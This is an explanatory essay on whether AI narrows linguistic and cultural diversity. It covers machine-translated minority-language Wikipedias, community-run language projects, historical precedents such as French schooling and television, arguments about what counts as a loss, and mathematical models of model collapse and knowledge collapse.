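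The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Sandoval's readers judged whether a Black American might say something, while Finch's students judged whether they would want to hear it from a chatbot playing a doctor or a shop assistant. Someone who speaks AAE with her brothers may not expect it from a doctor or a shop assistant. Finch and colleagues add that people are used to technology that uses standard English, so their preferences could change as they encounter technology that uses other varieties.

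Neither study establishes how much speakers care whether a system understands them, which it can do without imitating their dialect. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which speech recognition systems from large technology companies had error rates of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. They also cite research on AAE speakers who are frustrated at having to change how they talk so that a device will understand them. A device that forces people to switch directly discourages use of the dialect. A chatbot that understands AAE but answers in standard English at least lets users keep asking questions in AAE, and it adds no artificial AAE to the text from which later models learn.

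### Wikipedias by people who don't speak the language

For a language with few speakers, Wikipedia may be the largest collection of text online. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for models translating some African languages with millions of speakers, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022 a German research team found 27 languages for which Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text.

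This makes a feedback loop possible. A volunteer who wants to help a small edition translates an English article with software and publishes the result, although she can't read it. The edition has few other editors, so the mistakes stay. Developers then collect the page as a sample of the language and train their next model on it. Someone else uses that model to translate more articles, with the old mistakes and perhaps new ones.

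Suppose the software translates "spring", the season, with the word for a metal coil. If 50 machine-translated articles about climate contain this error and only three articles by speakers use the right word, a model will probably learn the wrong one. A speaker would notice the error at once, but Kevin Scannell, who builds software for endangered languages, told MIT Technology Review that such models learn from raw text alone, without a grammar book or dictionary.

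The evidence is strongest for the first step, in which machine translations enter a Wikipedia edition and stay there. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40 and 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the longer pages contained some machine-translated text. Both figures are rough, because the first relies on volunteers' impressions and the second doesn't distinguish pages with one machine-translated paragraph from pages translated entirely by machine.

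Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) documents the decision by Wikimedia's Language Committee on 12 September 2025 to accept a proposal to close the edition. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had first used experimental translation programs and later tools such as Google Translate, which added Greenlandic in June 2024. The results were often nonsense, and the only active administrator, who had studied the language academically, had to find and delete them. The committee cited the risk of harm to Greenlandic and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It moved any remaining content to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

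AI made the Greenlandic Wikipedia worse, but its basic problem, a lack of Greenlandic writers, began long before. *Greenland*, by the research institute Eurac Research, describes other pressures on the language. Many Greenlanders go to university in Denmark, where teaching is in Danish or English, and public authorities often write legal documents in Danish. Greenlandic is still the first language of most people in Greenland, even though it has had almost no Wikipedia. Hardly anyone in Nuuk reads this edition, so its poor quality probably does the language little direct harm. Learners abroad and people who rely on translation software trained on such pages are at greater risk.

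The later steps of the loop are less certain. The closure shows that poor translations entered Wikipedia, but not that they made any later model worse. Companies keep much of their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of these pages a model has learned from, or whether developers filtered them out. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, told MIT Technology Review that he finds it hard to imagine there will be no consequences. That is an informed prediction, which researchers could test fairly simply by training two translation models, one with the machine-translated pages and one without, and asking speakers to compare the results.

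Experts still worry because machine translation could make up a large share of the training text in a minority language. If Wikipedia supplied half of that text, and half of the Wikipedia text was uncorrected machine translation, a quarter of what the model learned from would be machine-translated. In English, the same number of bad pages would be a tiny share of the billions available.

Case reports like these can prove that something happens, but not how often. Journalists look for troubled Wikipedia editions, and editors are more likely to contact them when the problem is serious. MIT Technology Review acknowledges that good data on the scale of the problem are lacking. If speakers audited a random sample of Wikipedia's more than 340 language editions, the results would give a better idea of how many are affected.

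Even before AI, people could fill a small Wikipedia with bad text. In August 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for the Scots edition, at least a third of the total. He mostly wrote English with Scottish-looking spellings, much as models respell standard English to imitate AAE. Critics had called the edition's language a parody as early as 2008, but nobody had stopped him. After the press reported the story, Scots speakers helped review the articles, and editors deleted most of the teenager's. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021 and about 34,000 in late 2026.

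Bots, simple programs that fill in standard sentences from a database, can produce pages even faster. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reviews a study of six European minority-language editions. Between January 2018 and March 2021, the edition in Low German, a language of northern Germany, grew from 27,342 articles to 85,467, while its active users rose only from 52 to 70. The number of articles per active user therefore rose from about 530 to about 1,220. Bots had written over half of the articles in five of the six editions. The study's publisher is one that many consider predatory, meaning that it charges authors and checks little, but the article counts are public. The study's author fears that so many short, thin entries make the languages look second-rate.

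AI can produce fluent-looking text on any subject with almost no effort. The Scots teenager needed years to write what a volunteer with a translation program could produce in weeks, and a bot's stock sentences are easy to recognise. 404 Media reports that AI translations have added unsourced sentences to Wikipedia articles and swapped their sources. It also reports that Wikipedia has banned AI-generated content after editors were overwhelmed. But each language edition largely makes its own rules. A ban only works if somebody who knows the language enforces it, and the Greenlandic edition had one such person.

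### Projects that speakers control

In January 2026, four months after the Greenlandic decision, the Wikipedia edition in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, won official recognition after 16 years in the Incubator. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the edition was dormant for much of that time, until a group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. Greenlandic has far more speakers, but the Nawat edition had an organised group willing to write it.

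The Inari Sámi of northern Finland, whose language has only a few hundred speakers, built a Wikipedia in that language. Brecciaroli (2021), in *The Inari Saami Wikipedia*, explains that the Inari Saami Language Association wanted articles that children could use for homework. Students of the language write some of them as part of their courses. National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?* puts the total at 6,050 articles. The association also publishes a newspaper at least five times a week and is developing spelling and grammar checkers with a Norwegian university.

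Linguists can build a spell-checker from a dictionary and hand-written grammar rules, so it doesn't need the millions of sentences a language model learns from. It also helps people write the language, which adds genuine text to the record. But the revival of Inari Sámi began with "language nests", nurseries where adults speak only that language to the children. These opened in the 1990s, long before the Wikipedia edition, so any new speakers they produced are not evidence that the digital tools create speakers, though the tools do give the children something to read.

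The best-known AI project of this kind belongs to Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It had an archive of interviews with older native speakers and too few people to transcribe them. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori sentences in ten days, and it used the recordings to train a speech recognition system. The station later reported that the system was 92 per cent accurate. It has also built tools to help learners with pronunciation.

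Te Hiku keeps control of the recordings. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship, and allows only uses that benefit Māori. The station turned down companies that wanted the data because it did not want outsiders to sell the language back to its speakers. Mozilla's Common Voice, by contrast, lets anyone use its recordings free of charge, including the biggest AI companies. Its volunteers record sentences in many languages, with large collections in Catalan and Kinyarwanda. Open data make leading models more likely to learn a language, so a community that keeps the power to refuse may find its language missing from the chatbots its children use.

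A community that guards its own recordings may still be unable to stop a company from training on its language. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition system it released in 2022, on data that included more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had taken the audio from the web without asking Māori.

There is little evidence that such tools produce new speakers. New Zealand's census counted about 186,000 people who could speak Māori in 2018 and about 214,000 in 2023. Te Hiku was building its tools during those years, but the state was also funding Māori broadcasting and schools were teaching more of the language, so the rise can't be credited to speech recognition. The clearest benefit is in the archive, where transcripts work against erasure by letting learners find and study how native speakers talked, even if they produce no new speakers.

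Stanford HAI's *How can AI support language digitization* sets out an order in which tools become useful to a small language. Software that analyses word forms and reads printed pages comes first, then speech recognition for transcription, with translation and language models near the end. Contributors to Greenlandic Wikipedia used translation tools before there were enough speakers to check the output. Te Hiku started with speakers' recordings and a task they had chosen.

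### How many languages the models handle

Castillo Parra and Dawson say in *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?* that ChatGPT officially supported 59 of about 7,100 living languages in 2026, or 0.8 per cent. Google Translate supported 249 languages and varieties in November 2026. Castillo Parra and Dawson campaign for a multilingual internet, and their percentage makes the gap look larger than it is for most people, because a few dozen languages are spoken by well over half of the world's population and support lists start with the largest. The percentage is a fair description for speakers of the remaining thousands of languages.

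Official support does not guarantee good quality. Greenlandic is on Google's list, yet Wikimedia's committee named Google Translate as a source of nonsense. A chatbot may also handle an unlisted language fairly well because its training data included some of it. Quality tests cover far fewer languages than the lists do. OpenAI's human-translated version of MMLU, a standard exam for models, covers 14 languages besides English, including Swahili and Yoruba. The leading models of 2026 probably handle dozens of languages well, but nobody has tested enough of the others to give a number.

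Having many speakers doesn't guarantee good coverage. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries are under-represented despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. Those speakers can at least expect companies to want their business. Companies have no such incentive to support a language with 500 speakers, so its coverage will probably depend on projects like those of the Inari Sámi.

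Most speakers of small languages also speak a larger one, which they can use with a chatbot. A Greenlandic teenager who gets a garbled answer in Greenlandic can ask again in Danish. She loses nothing immediately, but she now uses Danish for one more part of her life. To detect this shift, surveys would need to ask not only how often teenagers use AI, but also which language bilingual teenagers use with chatbots and whether they used to do the same things in the other one. Islands Business' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (2026) reports that almost half of the world's 7,168 living languages are already endangered, and most of them were losing speakers through this kind of shift before chatbots existed.

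## Earlier spreads of standard languages, and what counts as a loss

Records of past language shifts cover several generations, which no study of AI can do yet. Printing, compulsory schooling and broadcasting each spread a standard form of a language to people who spoke something else. French schools helped push Breton and Occitan out of most homes, while decades of television left most regional accents in place. AI's long-run effect may depend on whether it is more like schooling or television.

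### Print and written standards

In 1490 William Caxton, England's first printer, complained in a preface that he did not know which English to print. He told of a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "egges". The woman, whose own word was "eyren", answered that she spoke no French. A printer who wanted to sell one book across the country had to choose between such words. Over the next three centuries, printers, schoolmasters and dictionary-makers settled on one spelling for almost every English word, and "eyren" disappeared.

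Speech was slower to follow the written standard. In France, the Ordinance of Villers-Cotterêts of 1539 made French the language of laws, contracts and parish records. It was aimed mainly at Latin, but it also shut the country's other languages out of official writing. *French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023), an economic study of how France came to share a language, cites a historian who found that even leading provincial families took another three centuries to adopt French in everyday speech. In 1794, the revolutionary politician Henri Grégoire estimated that only 3 million of France's 29 million people could speak French.

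Illiteracy explains part of the delay, since printed French had little effect on farmers who couldn't read. But literacy does not always displace a dialect. Almost everyone in German-speaking Switzerland reads and writes standard German but speaks Swiss German at home and at work. Most of the evidence that AI makes people's language more alike concerns writing, and a community can write in one variety and speak another for centuries.

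### Compulsory French

In 1833 the French education minister, François Guizot, required every commune with more than 500 inhabitants to provide a primary school for boys. Teachers had to teach in French, and inspectors checked that they used only approved books. By 1863 only 92 of 65,338 public primary schools taught in a local language. One of Guizot's advisers wrote that each school should be "a colony of French language in a conquered land". Lespoux (2021) explains that the policy aimed for the regional languages, which officials called "patois", to disappear rather than exist alongside French. Teachers often beat pupils who spoke one, or gave them a token of shame called the *symbole*.

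The cut-off at 500 inhabitants allowed Blanc and Kubo to estimate the law's effect. A village of 510 people was much like one of 490, except that the law applied only to the larger one. If local speech is suddenly closer to French just above the cut-off, the schools are the likely cause. The evidence on speech comes from a linguistic atlas, for which the surveyor Edmond Edmont visited hundreds of rural communes between 1897 and 1901 and asked how people there said 1,920 words and phrases.

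Blanc and Kubo took 50 basic words from the atlas and compared each local form with the one used in a town near Paris. They counted how many sounds they had to add, delete or replace to turn one form into the other, then divided by the length of the longer form. In ordinary spelling, turning the southern word *ceu* ("sky") into *ciel* takes one insertion and one replacement. *Ciel* has four letters, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. The distance for *cel*, another local form, is 0.25.

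By about 1900, the law had reduced the distance from French by at least 20 per cent. A village that would otherwise have been at 0.50 was therefore at 0.40 or lower. The effect appeared at 500 inhabitants but not at the other cut-offs the researchers tried. A rule against nepotism on local councils used the same threshold, but it probably did not change everyday words such as the one for sky. The estimate does not cover Breton, a Celtic language, because the atlas surveyed Romance languages such as Occitan. It is also consistent with up to four fifths of the distance having survived two generations of schooling.

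*Language transmission in France in the course of the 20th century* (2002) reports that a ministerial order of 7 June 1880 made French the only language of education. The Ferry laws of 1881 and 1882 made primary schooling free and compulsory. Yet *Survey on the use of Breton* reports that most people in western Brittany still spoke only Breton before the First World War. Many people whose teachers had punished them for speaking Breton must therefore have later raised their own children in it.

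Breton collapsed when parents stopped speaking it to their children. Le Pipec (2014), in *Le breton, langue-totem ?*, dates this mainly to the period from the 1940s to the 1960s. In a typical place, only about ten years separated an age group that spoke almost entirely Breton from one that spoke entirely French. About 90 per cent of Breton-speaking fathers did not speak the language to their children, compared with 65 per cent of fathers who spoke Corsican, 58 per cent for Basque and 47 per cent for Alsatian. Breton-speaking mothers were often even keener than fathers for their children to have the language of success at school and in society. Corsican and Basque children also went to schools that taught in French, so schooling alone cannot explain why Breton did so much worse.

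About 1.2 million people spoke Breton every day in the 1950s, according to the opinion article *Is there complicity in Breton's decline?* (Penneg, 2025). Surveys by the regional government put the number of speakers at 214,000 in 2018 and 107,000 in 2024 (Région Bretagne, *Enquête sociolinguistique 2024 sur les langues de Bretagne*, 2025). Speakers in 2018 were 70 years old on average, so deaths explain much of this drop. But deaths alone would probably not halve the number in six years, and differences between the two samples may have exaggerated the fall.

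The decline of Occitan seems to have begun earlier. In one southern region near Spain, INSEE, the French statistics office, traces the drop in transmission from parents to children to the generations between the world wars. It also cites people leaving the countryside, where the regional language had been kept up. French schools now teach the languages they once suppressed, and 78 per cent of the children who speak Breton learned it mainly through teaching. But according to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, enrolment in regional-language classes is growing too slowly to offset the loss of speakers.

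### Radio and television

By 1960 nearly nine in ten American households had a television, and national broadcasters mostly used a standard accent. Many people expected regional speech to fade. The sociolinguist William Labov and his team surveyed American and Canadian pronunciation by telephone in the 1990s. *The Organization of Dialect Diversity in North America*, which draws on their first 500 speakers, concludes that cities such as New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles differed more in speech than they had 50 or 100 years earlier. Around the Great Lakes, the vowel in "cod" had moved so far that outsiders could hear the word as "cad". In the South, other vowels were moving in roughly the opposite direction.

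In *Talk the Talk?*, the Canadian linguist Jack Chambers argues that the mass media spread words and catchphrases but not sounds or grammar. He cites Labov's observation that the speech of inner-city African Americans in Philadelphia was moving away from other dialects, although they heard standard English on television and at school for up to eight hours a day. He also describes Vincent, a hearing boy who still did not speak at three, although his deaf parents, who signed to him, had encouraged him to watch television so that he would learn. He adds that Provençal, a variety of Occitan, was in steep decline before broadcasting began.

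Labov's finding describes a period that has since ended. In *Boomer Peak or Gen X Cliff?*, Renwick, Stanley and colleagues analysed recordings of 135 white speakers from seven generations in the US state of Georgia. They found that the traditional Southern vowels gave way in the late twentieth century to a system shared across many regions. Migration from other states is a more plausible cause than television, because the Southern accent was strongest among the baby boomers, the first generation to grow up with television, and declined sharply in the next generation.

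The best evidence that television can affect pronunciation comes from Glasgow. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues studied two features associated with London's Cockney dialect: saying "fink" for "think", and replacing the "l" in words like "milk" with a vowel. The sample was 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district (Stuart-Smith 2017, *Bridging the gap(s)*). By 2003 each feature appeared in about a third of the places where it could. The surrounding sounds predicted their use best, followed by the speaker's social habits and then strong emotional involvement with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London. Contact with friends and relatives in England was a weaker predictor.

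A correlation cannot show that the programme changed anyone's speech, since teenagers who already liked sounding that way may have been drawn to it. Linguists had noticed the features in Glasgow in the 1950s, three decades before *EastEnders*. For a third feature, "v" for "th" in words like "smooth", the link with television disappeared when the researchers left out one unusual speaker. The vowels they examined showed no link. Even if television helped, it spread a London working-class pronunciation rather than the standard that teachers and newsreaders used. Stuart-Smith does cite research from Brazil that links watching soap operas with more standard verb forms, so Chambers goes too far when he says there is no evidence of any effect on grammar.

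### Which of these conditions AI meets

Standard languages changed people's speech most where people had to use the standard, gained from using it, and spoke with someone who answered and corrected them. The change became nearly irreversible once parents stopped passing on the local language.

| Influence | Did people have to use the standard? | Did using it pay? | Did it answer the individual? | Did parents stop passing on local speech? |
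|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print before mass schooling | Only in official documents | For the few who wrote | No | Rarely |
| French schools | Yes | Yes, increasingly | Yes, through teachers | Yes, after several generations |
| Radio and television | No | Little | No | Not because of broadcasting |
| AI assistants | Rarely | Often | Yes | No evidence so far |

No law requires anyone to write with AI, although employers can come close to requiring it by building it into software that staff have to use. The rewards for using it are more obvious than the compulsion. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers judged AI users to be richer and better educated, and models have rated people who write in African American English (AAE) less favourably.

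However, AI could also make the standard language less necessary. A Breton mother in 1950 had good reason to fear that poor French would hold her child back. If software can turn speech in a dialect into formal prose when an office requires it, a child loses less by speaking the dialect at home. This would work only for dialects the software can process, and nobody has tested whether parents reason this way.

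Chambers's evidence about television applies less well to chatbots, because a chatbot replies. Peter Trudgill, a linguist who rejects the Glasgow conclusion, holds that accents change only through face-to-face interaction. But Cole and Jeffries (2026) report in *Accent Change without Face-to-Face Interaction among University Students during Covid-19* that he concedes telephone and video calls might count. If a voice conversation with a machine also counts, even his theory allows AI to influence accents, though it rules out television. Yakura and colleagues have shown that people pick up a chatbot's word for an object within one session.

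People may still have less reason to sound like a chatbot than like their friends, since children don't need to sound like a chatbot to fit in at school. Cole and Jeffries describe an experiment in which New Zealanders shifted towards an Australian's pronunciation, and did so more if they had a favourable attitude to Australia. Friends do not always protect a local accent, though. North & South (2022) quotes a New Zealand teacher who noticed more and more pupils arriving with American accents, although they had never lived in America. Linguists had expected such accents to fade once children started school and copied their classmates, but they would not fade if enough classmates had the same accent. This is only an anecdote, but the same could happen if a whole class grew up talking to one voice assistant.

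*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places AI models in a sequence that includes speech, pictures, writing, print, film and video. Printing houses standardised the texts they published, but people went on spelling their letters as they liked. An AI assistant also writes text, so it can standardise an email to a cousin as easily as a newspaper article. It therefore reaches the private writing where dialect words used to survive.

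On this comparison, AI should affect writing more than television affected speech. Its effect on what families speak is harder to predict. According to Cole and Jeffries, a person's accent is fairly fixed by about 12 or 13, so the years before then matter most. Vincent did not learn to speak from television, which could not answer him. An AI that talks with a small child might teach far more, but no long-term study has tested this.

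### New variety and the avoidance of AI's style

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues that culture has so far resisted becoming uniform. Globalisation has reduced diversity on some broad measures, such as the number of languages, but new cultures keep appearing on a smaller scale. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in Nature, describes his argument and connects it with a desire to be distinctive. People deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI when they fear that readers will take their writing for a machine's.

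Acerbi is right that a count of languages misses much of the variety people create, but the new varieties may differ far less than the old ones did. Suppose people in a region replace two unrelated languages with 20 kinds of online slang that share 95 per cent of their words. The region then has ten times as many varieties, but on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for the distance between writers, two users of different slangs are about 0.05 apart, whereas speakers of the two old languages were nearly 1 apart.

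Creatives Unite's *AI is making journalistic language more repetitive and predictable* points out that many innovations in language begin as odd or mistaken usage, which language models tend to remove. This is a problem for Acerbi's argument if people let AI edit most of what they write, but it matters less for slang that teenagers invent in conversation.

The newspaper report gives no figures on how many people avoid AI's style, and the best evidence is still the rise and fall of "delve". But avoidance does not necessarily protect minority varieties. When the investor Paul Graham suggested in April 2024 that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, many Nigerians replied that the word was ordinary in their English. A Nigerian writer who now avoids it to escape suspicion has given up part of her own vocabulary because of AI, even if she has never used AI.

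### Whether a narrower culture would be a loss

Even if AI does narrow language and culture, someone who calls this a loss has to explain what is valuable about the variety. The usual case has four premises:

1. A language or dialect carries its speakers' identity.
2. Variety helps groups solve problems.
3. Some knowledge exists only in particular languages.
4. The change is unjust when one side does all the adapting.

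Any one of these could be enough to make some narrowing a loss, but they give people reasons to protect different things.

Evidence from Brittany suggests that people care about a language as part of their identity even when they cannot speak it. In the 2024 survey, 33 per cent of non-speakers wished they knew Breton, and 72 per cent of all respondents wanted schools to teach more of it. The region's president calls its languages part of Breton identity and a matter of "cultural biodiversity", according to Région Bretagne's *Résultats de l'étude sociolinguistique 2024*. Intamart describes "new speakers" who choose to take up France's regional languages as an act of identity.

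The same case shows that identity can outlive everyday use of the language. Only 2.7 per cent of respondents spoke Breton well or fairly well, yet Le Pipec finds it on road signs, in election leaflets and in popular songs, and suggests that it has become a kind of totem. People can evidently feel Breton while speaking French, so the premise is too strong if it means that a group's identity dies with its language. A weaker and more plausible version is that many people feel the absence of a language their grandparents spoke, and that symbolic uses such as road signs don't replace it. On this view, only what speakers themselves value deserves protection. That may include "kindly" in an email, but not every habit that a classifier can detect.

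In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports that researchers at USC argue from problem-solving that if AI makes people think and write alike, society risks losing some of its collective wisdom and ability to adapt. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they say 80, 100 and 150. Their individual errors average about 23, but the average of their estimates is 110, which is off by only 10. If all three instead accept a chatbot's estimate of 115, the average individual error falls to 15, but the error of the group's average rises to 15.

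The three people in this example need different estimates, but they could give them all in the same standard English. The premise is therefore a much stronger argument for variety of ideas than for variety of dialects. A common language may even make varied ideas more useful, because people can combine only the ideas they understand. *A Theory of Information, Variation* likewise treats knowledge in a standard form as easier to recombine. Losing a dialect would make a group worse at solving problems only if some ideas disappeared with it.

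A common language can bring other gains. Blanc and Kubo found that the places Guizot's law had affected later produced more members of the French Resistance and fewer Nazi collaborators. The law's schools also taught national history, so this effect can't be attributed to the shared language alone. Still, the finding is a reason not to count everything that unifies a country as a loss.

*Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?*, an online essay, warns that about 90 per cent of human culture could soon die. It shares the premise about knowledge, arguing that traditional cultures hold solutions nobody could easily rediscover. Its examples include artemisinin, a malaria drug derived from a plant used in Chinese medicine, and a way of digging pits that restored degraded farmland in the African Sahel.

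These examples show that traditional knowledge can be valuable, but not that it exists only in one language. The Chinese scientist Tu Youyou found a clue to extracting artemisinin in a medical handbook about 1,600 years old, so a written record preserved it. Farmers can teach one another to dig pits in any language. A third example, a leukaemia drug from a Caribbean sponge, counts against the argument because, according to the essay, scientists discovered the sponge by accident. One reader replied that the best remedy would be to record threatened cultures so that people could revive them later. Another answered that nobody can bring a culture back and that the result would only be re-enactment.

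Recording works well for recipes, remedies and stories if someone does it in time. It works less well for skills that people learn by practice and for facts that no interviewer thinks to ask about. Some knowledge also consists of the language itself. Linguists could not have established how children understand habitual "be" without speakers of AAE or good recordings of them. The premise is therefore true of some knowledge, and it applies most strongly to languages with few written or recorded sources, which are also the languages in which models are least likely to help.

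The complaint about injustice concerns how the change happens. Free Malaysia Today's *'AI colonialism'* (2025), which reports on the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, describes Western standards imposed at the expense of other identities and warns that people could start to see their own culture through a foreign lens. The Indians in that experiment did more of the adapting, though not all of it. Crismani's *The Risks of "Cultural Invisibility" in the Age of AI* treats the disappearance of minority voices as a new form of discrimination. French schools are the clearest precedent, because they made Breton children learn French without requiring Parisian children to learn Breton.

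Second-language writers have the best reply to this complaint. Long before ChatGPT, a Korean scientist had to write in English, and either spent evenings on it or paid an editor. AI may remove most of that burden. Taking it away to protect diversity would leave her with the old disadvantage, while native speakers would lose little. This is a strong reason to let people use AI to write standard English, but the arrangement is still unfair because she does all the adapting, even if it takes less effort. The same technology could let readers do some of it. For example, an email program could explain "do the needful" to a reader in Chicago without changing the writer's sentence.

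Speakers also have a right to change how they speak. Breton parents who chose French wanted their children to do well, and it would be wrong to ask a family to stay poor so that others can enjoy a more varied world. But these parents made their choice in a country whose schools had shamed children for speaking Breton, and they chose for descendants who could not object. A third of non-speakers now wish they knew Breton. Saying so in a survey takes little effort, but by 1999 about 40,000 people said they had learned the language in evening classes.

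The right to change one's language includes the right not to have it changed unasked. In the study by Navneet and colleagues, models removed many cultural markers even when the prompt asked only for clarity and grammar. A writer who notices that a model has removed "kindly" and prefers the new version has chosen the change. If she doesn't notice, the change was made without her choice, and her readers won't know she had used the word.

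## Mathematical models of the long run

Researchers have to use mathematical models to follow AI itself over several generations. A computer can simulate a hundred generations in minutes, and the result follows from the model's assumptions. Whether it describes the real future depends on how realistic those assumptions are. A model that leaves out children, for example, can't show how they would change the result.

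The main models deal with different parts of the feedback loop: what AI systems learn from one another (model collapse), what people make the effort to find out (knowledge collapse), how people write (linguistic monoculture), and what they believe (lock-in).

### Model collapse

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 sentences, one of which contains the word "dreich". A perfect model would learn to use the word once in 10,000 sentences. The developer then has it write 10,000 new sentences and trains the next model on those alone. On average one of them will contain "dreich", but the number varies by chance. The probability that none does is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. In that case the word is missing from the training data of the next model and every later one.

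If the word survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. The table shows the probability that a word has vanished after 1, 5 and 10 generations of perfect copying.

| Sentences with the word at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

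A word can disappear through this kind of copying even if nobody dislikes it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known and proved that if the copying continues forever, only one item will remain. An item that starts with a 60 per cent share has a 40 per cent chance of eventually disappearing.

That end is very far off, however. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the mathematics of population genetics to AI models. According to the paper, diversity, meaning the chance that two randomly chosen items differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/n per generation, where n is the number of samples. With 10,000 sentences, it would take about 7,000 generations to halve. Over the first few generations, perfect copying removes mainly rare items.

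Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text produced by the previous version. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. When the researchers mixed in 10 per cent of the original text each time, the model got only slightly worse.

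### Keeping human text in the mix

Developers have no reason to throw away all their older text. Their training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that language models became steadily worse at predicting the original text when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to the original data. The paper also proves that, for a simple type of model, adding the output keeps the error below a fixed limit.

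*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends this to a wider class of models. Developers can avoid collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as the models meet standard statistical conditions and each round has enough samples. If the conditions fail, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

But a model can avoid collapse in this sense and still lose rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that researchers use "model collapse" for several different things, including the loss of rare content and an error that grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the second definition. In their experiment with pictures of faces, the models trained on all the accumulated data still produced both men and women, but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. The first definition is the relevant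 one for dialect words.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this loss directly by training simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. These models choose each word based on the two before it. Each generation learned partly from the previous generation's output and partly from fresh sentences from the book. Le counted any word outside the 1,000 most common as rare.

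| Fresh human text per generation | Rare words left after 12 generations | Rare words in the fresh text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| 10% | 49% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| None, but all earlier text kept | 100% | |

The percentages are relative to the first training set. Results for *Moby-Dick* were almost the same. A calculation based only on word frequencies and chance, like the one for "dreich", predicted all these losses to within 3 percentage points. A little fresh text therefore reduces the losses a lot, but models trained with 10 per cent fresh text still lose half of their rare words.

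In Gilestro's model, diversity depends on the number of real samples rather than their share. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, even if the AI generates billions of samples. This sounds more reassuring than the previous result, but the two are compatible because rare words hardly affect Gilestro's measure of diversity. A training set could keep 95 per cent of its diversity while losing most of its rare words. Gilestro calculates that a developer needs 10,000 real samples every generation to have even a 63 per cent chance of including an item that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

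African American English (AAE) as a whole is in little danger of disappearing by chance alone. At the rate Deas and colleagues found in FineWeb-Edu, one document in 110,000, a training set of a billion documents would still contain about 9,000 in AAE. An expression that appears in only one or two of those documents is much less safe, as are languages with very little text, such as those whose Wikipedia editions have filled up with machine translations. General human text wouldn't help them much. Gilestro divided his items into ten topics and found that about half of a topic's rare items survived when he used all the real data on that topic, but only 7 per cent did when he spread the same amount over all ten.

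Developers often filter out machine-written text that looks odd. This tends to remove rare words, and can remove more of them than chance alone. When Le kept only the half of the output that was most predictable according to a reference model, 2 per cent of the rare words remained after 12 generations, compared with 20 per cent without a filter. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56 per cent, but it also kept the models' mistakes, which made them worse at predicting human text. So in practice, someone who knows the language has to distinguish unusual words from wrong ones.

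Keeping old text doesn't keep a model up to date when facts change. Le also trained models on facts about 2,000 invented people, some of whom moved to another city between model generations. When 40 per cent moved each time and 30 per cent of the text was fresh, models that built directly on their predecessors named a former home for 21 per cent of the people. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3 per cent. Tuchman worried that the mass media would pass on outdated portrayals of women, and a model that learns mostly from earlier models could pass on outdated portrayals of any group whose life has changed.

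Fresh text may also be hard to identify. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them in her own words. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, although the choice of films came from ChatGPT.

### Knowledge collapse

People can choose their sources, whereas models learn from whatever developers give them. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asked whether this choice would protect rare knowledge. He represents knowledge as a curve much like a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the two ends. In each round, 25 people each choose between three options:

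- Pay the full price for a random sample from the whole curve, which stands for reading in an archive or finishing a book.
- Pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from the middle.
- Do nothing.

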